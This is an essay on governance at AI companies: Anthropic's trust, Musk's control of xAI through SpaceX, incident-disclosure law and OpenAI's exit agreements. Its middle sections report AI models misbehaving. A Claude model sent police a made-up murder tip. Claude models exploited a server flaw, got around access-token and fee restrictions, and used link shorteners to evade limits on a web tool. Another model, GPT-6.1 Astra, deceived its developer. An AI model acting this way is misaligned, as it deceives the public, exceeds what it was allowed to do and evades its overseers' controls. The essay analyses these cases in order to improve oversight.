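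The trust and the founder share can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Investors cannot force the founders to chase short-term profit, and the founders cannot simply appoint a friendly board. A sale of the whole company would normally need both board approval and a shareholder vote, so either the trust's directors or the founders could stop it. The board has final authority over questions such as whether to release a dangerous model, and the founders' 50.1% does not help them there.

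This case is strong when the threat is a hostile investor but weaker when it is the founders themselves. The most likely threat to Anthropic's mission is probably a sincere belief among its leaders that the world is better off if they stay ahead, because that belief would justify almost any amount of haste. The trust is the only part of the structure that could resist the leaders, and they can overrule it if enough employees agree. For most of 2026, the trust's directors did not have a working majority on the board.

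To show that the trust can restrain the founders, its directors would have to make them do something expensive that they did not want to do, and the decision would have to hold. Fried told Gioino that somebody might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. Sutskever and Murati, who saw OpenAI's crisis most closely, have not copied it so far. Neither gave outside guardians power over investors at their new companies.

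## Elon Musk's control of xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which has owned it since February 2026. xAI makes the Grok chatbot and is one of the largest AI developers. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and only he can appoint its directors. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust, by contrast, can at least appoint directors whom the chief executive did not choose.

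### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had given up that status, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change probably made little legal difference, since the law requires so little of such companies' directors, but xAI no longer had a public purpose against which anyone could judge its conduct.

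In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, which Musk also controlled. SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. Four months later SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares to the public at $135 each, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The sale raised about $75 billion and valued the company at nearly $1.8 trillion.

### Only Musk can dismiss Musk

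SpaceX's two main classes of shares are Class A, with one vote per share, and Class B, with ten. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus, Musk would have 82.4% of the votes after the listing. He holds about 46% of the shares. About 1.3 billion of his Class B shares are restricted stock, which he keeps only if SpaceX meets performance targets and other conditions. He can already vote these shares, which carry about a fifth of all the votes.

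Class B holders elect 51% of the board, rounded up, or five of the eight directors. Musk can also fill the other three seats as long as he holds a majority of the combined vote. Class B shares usually convert to Class A when sold, and holders other than Musk own only about 477 million Class B shares. He could therefore cut his holding to around 3.7% of the company, all in Class B, and still choose five directors.

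The charter also takes away the board's most important power over a chief executive, the power to dismiss him. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. In 2023 four OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman without needing anyone else's approval, but SpaceX's other seven directors could not remove Musk even if they all agreed.

SpaceX is a controlled company, but five of its eight directors count as independent under Nasdaq's rules. Several of them have long ties to Musk. Ira Ehrenpreis sits on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company, and Steve Jurvetson sat on it for eleven years. Luke Nosek, like Musk, co-founded PayPal.

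### What a SpaceX shareholder can do in court

To bring a derivative suit on SpaceX's behalf, shareholders must hold at least 3% of its shares, alone or together, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. In Delaware, one share can be enough. A Tesla shareholder who owned nine shares brought the suit that led a judge there to cancel Musk's 2018 pay award. Besides Musk, the only holder that SpaceX listed with more than 5% of either class of its shares was a group of funds run by Antonio Gracias, one of its directors. Outside investors would therefore probably have to bring together several large institutions to reach 3%.

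Shareholders would then have to prove more than they would in Delaware. Texas law presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith and on an informed basis. The plaintiff must rebut that presumption and show a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. The same test applies when a director has a personal interest in a deal, so a shareholder could lose even after showing that SpaceX overpaid one of Musk's other companies.

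SpaceX's bylaws send nearly all shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, without a jury. Under the final prospectus, arbitration is a fallback for when a court refuses to transfer a case to the Business Court, although Fortune (2026) reported that every claim must go to binding arbitration. Shareholders cannot bring class actions in court or in arbitration. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026) describes these provisions together as apparently among the most comprehensive that any major newly listed company has adopted.

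The ban on class actions may matter more than the choice of court. Suppose a misleading statement costs 100,000 small investors $2,000 each. Together they have lost $200 million, but few lawyers would take a case worth $2,000. SpaceX warned that the cost of a small claim could exceed what the shareholder might recover. Investors who had sold Twitter stock brought a class action against Musk, and in March 2026 a federal jury in California found that two statements he made in May 2022, while he was buying the company, broke securities law. He has challenged the verdict. SpaceX's bylaws are meant to rule out a similar suit by its own shareholders.

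Shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote face similar obstacles. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that a proposer needs 3% of the voting shares, but elsewhere in the document it describes the Texas rule as requiring either 3% or $1 million worth, which is far less. The proposer must also solicit support from the holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so no one can do this without asking Musk.

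None of this binds the SEC. In 2018 it accused Musk of misleading Tesla's investors with posts about taking the company private. He settled without admitting the allegation, paid $20 million and stepped down as Tesla's chairman for three years.

### Deals among Musk's companies

Musk often leads both the buyer and the seller. The table gives the main transactions involving xAI and X.

| Deal | Price | Who decided | Who gained |
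|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips redirected from Tesla to X and xAI, by mid-2024 | About 12,000 chips, exchanged for later deliveries | Musk | X and xAI, which got scarce chips sooner |
| xAI buys X, March 2025 | $33 billion in xAI shares | Musk led both companies; unclear whether disinterested directors or shareholders voted separately | X's investors, who received shares in a fast-growing AI company |
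| SpaceX invests in xAI, 2025 | About $2 billion | Unclear | xAI, which got cash; SpaceX's stake doubled on paper by the merger |
| Tesla invests in xAI, January 2026 | $2 billion | Tesla, after an advisory shareholder vote; Musk's part unclear | xAI, which got cash; Tesla was up 28% on paper when SpaceX listed |
| SpaceX buys xAI, February 2026 | $250 billion in SpaceX shares | Musk led both companies; unclear whether disinterested directors or shareholders voted separately | xAI's investors, who received a fifth of the combined company |

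Fortune (2026) described these deals as part of a longer history of Musk mixing his companies' finances, going back to Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, a solar firm that his cousins had founded and he chaired. When xAI bought X, Musk valued xAI at $80 billion. At that valuation, X's investors got about 29% of the combined business, and xAI's investors accepted a smaller share of an AI company in return for part of a social network.

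Tesla's investment is the only one of these deals on which outside shareholders are known to have voted. In November 2025, Tesla shareholders cast about 1.06 billion votes for investing in xAI and 916 million against, with more than 470 million abstentions. The totals do not separate out Musk's shares, so they do not show how disinterested shareholders voted. The vote was advisory, and Tesla invested two months later.

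The merger with SpaceX turned Tesla's stake in xAI into almost 19 million SpaceX shares, worth about $2.6 billion at the offer price. The investment has therefore done well for Tesla's shareholders so far, but Musk still had a conflict of interest because he was raising money for one of his companies from another.

The SpaceX merger involved much larger sums. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and that each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. A mistake in either valuation would transfer value from one company's shareholders to the other's. If xAI was worth only $150 billion, for example, SpaceX's old shareholders exchanged a company worth $1 trillion for 80% of one worth $1.15 trillion, and lost $80 billion. Musk owned shares in both companies, so he would have gained overall from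 this error only if he owned a larger percentage of xAI than of SpaceX.

Some evidence supports the price. Employees of xAI could choose cash instead, at $75.46 a share, the same price investors had paid in xAI's latest funding round. Outsiders supplied most of the money in that round, though Tesla supplied a tenth. The price they paid is better evidence than a figure Musk chose himself, but it doesn't show whether SpaceX's shares were correctly priced relative to xAI's.

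SpaceX's shareholders also took on xAI's costs. The AI business, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, while SpaceX's connectivity business, which includes Starlink satellite internet, earned $4.4 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX invested $7.7 billion of capital in AI, more than three times as much as in rockets and satellites combined. This spending will pay off if AI proves as valuable as Musk expects. xAI's investors benefited whether or not it does, because they no longer had to provide the money themselves.

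Gracias, another director, also has a conflict of interest. Subsidiaries of xAI have agreed to pay about $20 billion over the life of three leases for computing equipment owned by his investment firm, Valor, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Gracias does not count as independent, but he sits on the committee that oversees executives' pay and recommends directors. SpaceX also bought $131 million of Tesla Cybertrucks in 2025 at full retail price. The sum is trivial for SpaceX, but a customer ordering that many vehicles would normally expect a discount.

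SpaceX said that once its shares were listed, its audit committee would review deals with insiders, and that members with an interest in a deal could not take part in reviewing it. The committee's first members were to be Glein and Jurvetson, two venture capitalists. The policy came too late to cover the xAI merger. The new charter also lets Musk pursue business opportunities, including starting another AI company, without offering them to SpaceX, unless they reach him solely in his role there.

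### The Tesla shareholders' suit over xAI

Musk had long presented Tesla as an AI company when he founded xAI separately. Between May 24 and June 13, 2024, three groups of Tesla shareholders filed derivative suits in Delaware. They alleged that xAI was an opportunity belonging to Tesla, that Musk misused Tesla's assets and traded on inside information, and that the board failed to supervise him, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Tesla's Texas Forum Bylaw*. They also alleged that he moved Tesla's money and staff to xAI and X, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026).

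A few hours after the last suit was filed, Tesla's shareholders approved the company's move to Texas and a bylaw requiring derivative suits to be brought in Texas courts. Tesla had announced the plan in April, before anyone sued. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects Race to the Courthouse* (2026), the case passed to Vice Chancellor Bonnie David on April 2, 2026, after Musk had accused the court's head, Kathaleen McCormick, of bias, and David dismissed it on April 13 because of the bylaw. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* reported that she noted the plaintiffs did not claim anyone had misled shareholders about the bylaw's effect.

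The lead plaintiffs, a Rhode Island public pension fund and a Cleveland union fund, asked the Delaware Supreme Court on May 13 to revive the case (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026)). The court does not appear to have ruled. If the funds lose, they can try again in Texas, but Tesla adopted its own 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits in 2025, and the funds may not own nearly enough stock to meet it.

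No court has considered whether Musk wronged Tesla. To win on the main claim, the funds would have to show that Tesla could and should have pursued a chatbot business. Musk could reply that Tesla makes cars and robots and had never tried to build a chatbot business. Tesla later paid $2 billion for a small stake in the company the funds say it should have owned, which helps their case. After the merger, that stake became about 0.15% of SpaceX.

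Even a successful suit can change little. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's 2018 Tesla pay award. The court left in place the finding that Tesla's directors had breached their duty, according to the shareholder's lawyers in Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Law Firms Representing Tesla Shareholder Issue Statement* (2025), but it awarded only nominal damages.

### Grok's sexualised images

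In late December 2025 X began letting users ask Grok to edit pictures posted on the site. People quickly used it to undress women in photographs without their consent, and some of the images appeared to show children. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

Musk, who was xAI's chief executive, president and treasurer and also a director, could have switched the feature off at any time. The other xAI directors could have pressed him to act, but SpaceX's directors could not, because SpaceX did not own xAI until February. Apple and Google could have removed the apps from their stores.

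On January 9, xAI limited image generation through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. This was a poor remedy, since anyone willing to pay could still use the tool. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. On January 14, xAI announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothes, such as bikinis, for any user of X. California's attorney general opened another investigation the same day.

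The timing suggests that xAI acted because of pressure from governments. It introduced its first restriction more than a week into a public outcry, and a much stronger one only after it had begun to lose access to entire countries. SpaceX later acknowledged in its prospectus that it had lost access to certain markets because of regulators. There is no public sign that xAI's board intervened. Advertisers do not seem to have been decisive either, and they had limited leverage over a business that depended on investors to cover its losses. The outcry did not deter those investors, and Tesla bought its stake in xAI that same month.

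The legal consequences have passed to SpaceX. Ireland's data protection regulator opened a large inquiry in February. Two proposed class actions in California accuse xAI of enabling the images, and the city of Baltimore has sued SpaceX by name. SpaceX has said it will defend itself vigorously. In June it still offered a "Spicy" mode for Grok's images, and it warned investors that such modes carry a higher risk of explicit content and non-consensual imagery.

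SpaceX planned committees for audit and for pay and nominations, but no safety committee like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Without one, the directors are more likely to learn about a dangerous feature from Musk or his managers. Shareholders would also find it much harder to sue the board for ignoring obvious warnings than they would in Delaware.

Separate ownership has offered SpaceX limited protection from disputes involving Musk's other businesses. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's local assets over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time (SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)).

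### The case for founder control

Musk's defenders can point out that SpaceX carried more than 80% of the mass launched to orbit worldwide in 2025. It spent $3 billion that year developing Starship, a rocket meant eventually to reach Mars, and shareholders who wanted quick profits might have refused to fund it. Musk also owns nearly half of SpaceX, so he bears nearly half of any loss from a bad decision. The prospectus disclosed the terms, so the people who bought shares in June were not deceived.

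Tesla offers better evidence that investors want Musk in charge, because he owns only about a fifth of it and the other shareholders could outvote him. In 2024, 72% of the votes cast backed his disputed pay award. Washington Legal Foundation's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Shareholder Democracy in Musk Salary Dispute* (2025) treats that result as the owners' legitimate choice. The foundation had filed a brief on his side. But Musk would need a charter that prevents shareholders from removing him only if he lost their support.

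Musk's large stake in SpaceX is also a weaker safeguard when SpaceX deals with his other companies, because he can gain more through the other company than he loses through SpaceX. Independent directors and derivative suits are most useful in these deals, and SpaceX has weakened both.

Three large public investors objected before the listing. On May 13 the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and CalPERS, California's public pension fund, wrote to criticise six features of the plan, according to the Texas Lawbook: super-voting shares with no expiry date, the limits on removing Musk, arbitration, controlled-company status, the Texas barriers to derivative suits, and Musk's three simultaneous roles. Three weeks later the amended prospectus still contained all six, and SpaceX raised its $75 billion. Investors who dislike such terms can refuse to buy, but this has little effect when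 so many others want the shares.

### Meta's shareholder votes

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, with about 61% of the votes and roughly 13% of the shares. Meta's shareholders can at least record their disagreement. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that Meta report on the risks of false information made with generative AI. Around 17% of the votes cast supported the proposal, which looks like a heavy defeat.

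But Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes. If every shareholder had voted, the 17% support for the proposal would have been more than two-fifths of the 39% held by others. Many small shareholders do not vote, so support among other shareholders who voted was higher, probably around half. Even if all the others had voted for the proposal, it would have failed by 61 to 39.

Directors can learn from a vote like this that large investors are worried, and a board that cares about its reputation may respond, but the vote cannot force Zuckerberg to do anything. Litigation has put more pressure on him. In July 2025, he and other current and former Meta directors settled a derivative suit over users' privacy on the second day of a trial in Delaware. SpaceX's shareholders would need to hold about $53 billion of stock to bring a derivative suit.

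## Anthropic's false police tip and the duty to disclose incidents

Directors, shareholders and regulators can act only on problems they hear about, and with AI models they usually depend on the company to tell them. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's Claude models sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this in September, and told the police and then the public in October. AI safety law almost certainly did not require it to tell either.

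### The tip and the delay

The Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in the form for one of these cases. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page around the right time, and asked the police to get in touch, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

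Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Nobody had asked it to contact the police. The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why. The model had built its story from details on the page, so a detective who read it might have taken it seriously.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
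|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three other incidents, in which Claude broke into real computer systems | 12 |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses a fourth break-in | 53 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers the tip | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable and said Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, said Anthropic had told the department it would publish a report that Friday (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

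Anthropic told the police about the tip 81 days after it was sent. It did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, but the nine-day delay after that is harder to excuse. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found the tip in their records, and confirmed that it had gone to spam, only after Anthropic contacted them. Until then, Anthropic presumably could not rule out that detectives were looking for a suspect who did not exist. It could have phoned the department on the day it learned of the tip and investigated the cause afterwards.

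### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

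Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around restrictions instead of stopping. This explains the evasion of fees and limits fairly well but the police tip poorly, because there was no ban on submitting forms for the model to work around. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but by the company's own account, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

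The model apparently did not recognise a false statement to murder investigators as destructive, although most people would. Retraining might fix that, and Anthropic said it was changing its training. But somebody at Anthropic also designed an exercise that sent a model to random live websites without forbidding it to submit forms. That was an ordinary management mistake, and it is not publicly known who approved the exercise or whether any director heard about it before October.

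Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Dmytro Syzov's *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (2026, in Ukrainian) reported that the company will restore access once it is confident that it can control its agents. This was a real sacrifice, because a company learns less about how a model uses the web by testing it on imitation websites. But the suspension does not cover Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, where some of the incidents happened, or customers, whose agents can still fill in forms on real websites. Syzov also reported that Anthropic admitted its alignment training is not yet good enough for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer.

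### Three sets of rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic.

These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, their assessment of its catastrophic risks and the role outside evaluators played. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

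SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company can change that framework at any time, provided that it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law closely. New York's law differs mainly in having a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations.

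The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can do this. Anthropic signed the code, which is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Much of the information the code requires goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, and the public may see only a summary.

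| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published in full, apart from justified redactions | Much the same | Sent to the AI Office; summary published where needed |
| Report on a new model | Published by the time of release | Much the same | Sent to the AI Office; summary published where needed |
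| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalty is much larger than the American ones. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

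### Did Anthropic have to report the tip?

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any one of four things:

- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

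The tip was none of these. Nobody died or was hurt. The model deceived the police, not Anthropic, and there is no sign that it was trying to escape monitoring. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Claude Haiku 4.5 might not count as a frontier model either, because Anthropic has not published how much computing power was used to train it.

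If the spam filter had missed the tip and detectives had spent a month investigating an innocent man, Anthropic would still not have had to report anything to California. If officers had injured him during an arrest, a lawyer could at least argue that Anthropic had lost control of a model and that this had led to an injury, but the connection would be indirect.

The RAISE Act was not in force, and its amended definition would have led to the same answer. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering the tip, because it listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" among the events a developer might have to report. But the event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. The tip hardly meets that test, though a company that found dozens of similar cases together might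 have had to consider whether they did.

The European duty was in force in July, but the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking it until August 2. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, so the office could have fined it for failing to report a serious incident after that. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A spam message in Philadelphia fits none of these categories. The last could apply if a model sent a false tip to police in Paris or Berlin and they acted on it, because a wrongful investigation can violate a suspect's rights.

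General criminal law does not fill the gap. In Pennsylvania, people commit an offence if they pretend to give the police information about a crime when they know they have none, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip when the model sent it.

Anthropic published its report eleven days after it discovered the tip, so it would have met California's deadline if the tip had been reportable. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline unless it had told the state privately before then. All three deadlines start when the company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe that one has happened, so the 72 days Anthropic took to notice the tip would not have counted towards any of them. Those days made up most of the delay the police complained about. A fixed deadline for detection would be hard to write, because no company can promise to find everything. But without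 one, a company that searches its records carelessly will find fewer incidents to report and can report them later.

The rules also would not have required Anthropic to tell the police department, because incident reports go to a government office. California exempts these reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, beginning in 2027. Anthropic notified each agency and published an account, which was more than any of the three regimes would have required it to do for the people affected.

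The year's more serious incidents mostly seem to fall outside California's definition too. Claude's four break-ins and the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face injured no one, as far as is known, and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. They come closer to being reportable under the European rules, since the code mentions cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The deceptive behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, might come closer to fitting California's fourth category, but OpenAI has said too little about it to tell.

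The argument for a high reporting threshold is reasonable. A regulator that received a report every time a model filled in the wrong form would soon stop reading them, and companies might search less thoroughly if every discovery created legal work. But aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and the false murder tip was a near miss because it happened to land in a spam folder. California could collect such cases in a short quarterly list without treating each one as an emergency. Large developers already send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

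### Complaints that a company broke its own framework

In the best-known complaint under SB 53, filed in February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model misleading or sabotaging its developers. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required those safeguards.

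OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and it said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and gained from the ambiguity. Under SB 53, the clearer a company's promises are, the easier it is to prove that it broke them, so a cautious lawyer will prefer vague ones. California's attorney general could counter this by reading unclear passages against the company that drafted them, as courts often do with insurance policies. That would require a case, and the attorney general does not appear to have brought one under SB 53.

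Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so The Midas Project could complain publicly and ask the attorney general to act, but it could not sue under that law. ABC News reported that an AI safety group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but a private group has to rely on another law to do so. No public complaint seems to allege that SB 53 required Anthropic to report the police tip.

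### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, seventeen days after the report on the tip. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), risk factors take up about 30% of the prospectus's 240,000 words. They cover catastrophic harm, job losses, agents that act outside their instructions and the concentration of power in the AI industry. Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

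Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that these harms appear in the prospectus only as possible costs to Anthropic. For instance, it mentions excessive reliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of human skills that can result. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harms to everyone else. A company would have to explain in it who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

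The criticism is accurate, but it partly faults the prospectus for serving its legal purpose, which is to tell buyers how they could lose money. Some of Chakravorti's examples also have little to do with Anthropic, which could hardly have been expected to disclose them as consequences of its own products. They come from a register of AI harms that Chakravorti created, and include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI.

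As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must report on how it serves the people it affects, and his better argument is that these reports describe effort rather than results. The families in the murder cases on the Philadelphia website are among the people a model like Claude can affect. Anthropic could report results without waiting for a new law by publishing an annual count of incidents, with the time it took to find each one and tell those affected.

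The difference in detail also reflects who can sue. Investors can generally recover losses caused by a material false statement or omission in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They paid about $81 billion for shares in Anthropic's offering. If an omission led to a 5% fall in the price, they could claim around $4 billion, about 4,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Lawyers will therefore write far more to guard against investors' claims than against the penalty.

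Anybody can read a prospectus, so the public benefits from investors' rights. But the company only has to include a harm if it is large enough to matter to the share price. A false murder tip could seriously harm one family without measurably affecting a company worth $1.5 trillion.

The litigation risk that Anthropic warned about is a real disincentive to publish incident reports. The law did not require Anthropic to publish its October report, which gave critics and plaintiffs' lawyers material they would not otherwise have had. A competitor that never looked for such incidents, or never published them, would have seemed safer that week.

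### Outside auditors

On September 29, the day after Anthropic discovered the tip, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other technology leaders at the White House to sign a voluntary accord on AI safety. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to ABC News. It is not publicly known whether Amodei had heard about the tip by then.

The accord got its first firm deadlines on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are supposed to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. This could work if they spend the first month on practical arrangements, but it also lets a company pick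 an auditor with a similar view of good controls to its own. For SpaceX, which planned no safety committee on its board, even an internal team with a clear remit could be a significant change.

Anthropic's break-ins give some idea of what an outsider can add. The company found the first three by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done in tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it came across a set that the search had missed. That set contained the fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). SecurityWeek gave the same account and reported that METR was investigating the incidents.

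Anthropic had to compile a complete set of records for METR, which exposed the gap in its own search. The incident came to light without METR having to read anything. The case is good evidence for outside review, though a company could get some of the same benefit by requiring one internal team to hand its records to another.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On September 9 Anthropic reported that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. It discovered the police tip nineteen days later. The tip doesn't contradict the report, because a false tip is less severe than breaking into a company's systems, and the transcript may not have been among those searched. But a reader of the September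 report could easily have concluded that nothing else had gone wrong.

An auditor could test the search by planting 100 invented incidents of different kinds, including harmless-looking ones such as a form sent to the wrong office, and counting how many it caught. If it caught 80, it would probably be missing around a fifth of similar real incidents. Reading transcripts at random would not solve the problem, because if ten incidents were hidden among the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, somebody who read 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one. An independent test is particularly valuable because Anthropic uses Claude to review Claude's behaviour.

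An auditor could also ask questions that no search of transcripts would answer, such as who allowed a model to act on random live websites, how Anthropic decided that an incident had minimal impact, and why nine days passed before it called the police. At Anthropic, the answers would naturally go to the board's safety and risk committee, whose two members the trust appears to have chosen. Those directors would then get information that had not passed through the managers they supervise.

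How much this helps depends on terms the companies have not made public. Auditors who can see only the documents managers select will mostly confirm what managers already believe. A company that can replace a critical auditor without disclosing it will probably end up with one who avoids criticism. American law deals with this in financial auditing by requiring the audit committee of a listed company's board to hire and oversee the auditor, and the company to disclose when the auditor leaves. The companies could adopt both rules for safety audits and also agree to publish each auditor's main findings.

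## OpenAI's exit agreements and employees who speak out

Employees at AI companies see the tests and internal messages, so they often know about a problem before auditors or regulators do. But in May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat within days. California has since given some AI employees legal protection, and Congress has considered a broader law.

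### How the clause worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which they earn in stages, or "vest", over several years. Employees who left had sixty days to sign a "general release" or lose their vested equity, which people tend to treat like salary they have already received. In a general release, the two sides normally just give up legal claims against each other. OpenAI's version also required employees not to disparage the company and to keep the release itself secret.

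Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox broke the story. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, she wrote that the agreement banned former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who signed it and later broke it could lose their vested equity. Gizmodo reported that some people had just a week to decide. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

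Suppose an engineer leaves with $150,000 in savings and vested equity worth $2 million on paper, about 93% of her wealth. She thinks there is an 80% chance that a court would refuse to enforce the clause. Refusing to sign still costs her $400,000 on average, because she has a one in five chance of losing $2 million. She could not pay for a $300,000 lawsuit from her savings, and she could not easily sell equity to raise the money, because OpenAI is private and its staff depend on sales that it organises.

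OpenAI could also exclude former employees from those sales. If the engineer signed and then criticised the company, it could let her keep her equity but not invite her to the next sale. She would still have $2 million on paper but no way to turn it into cash.

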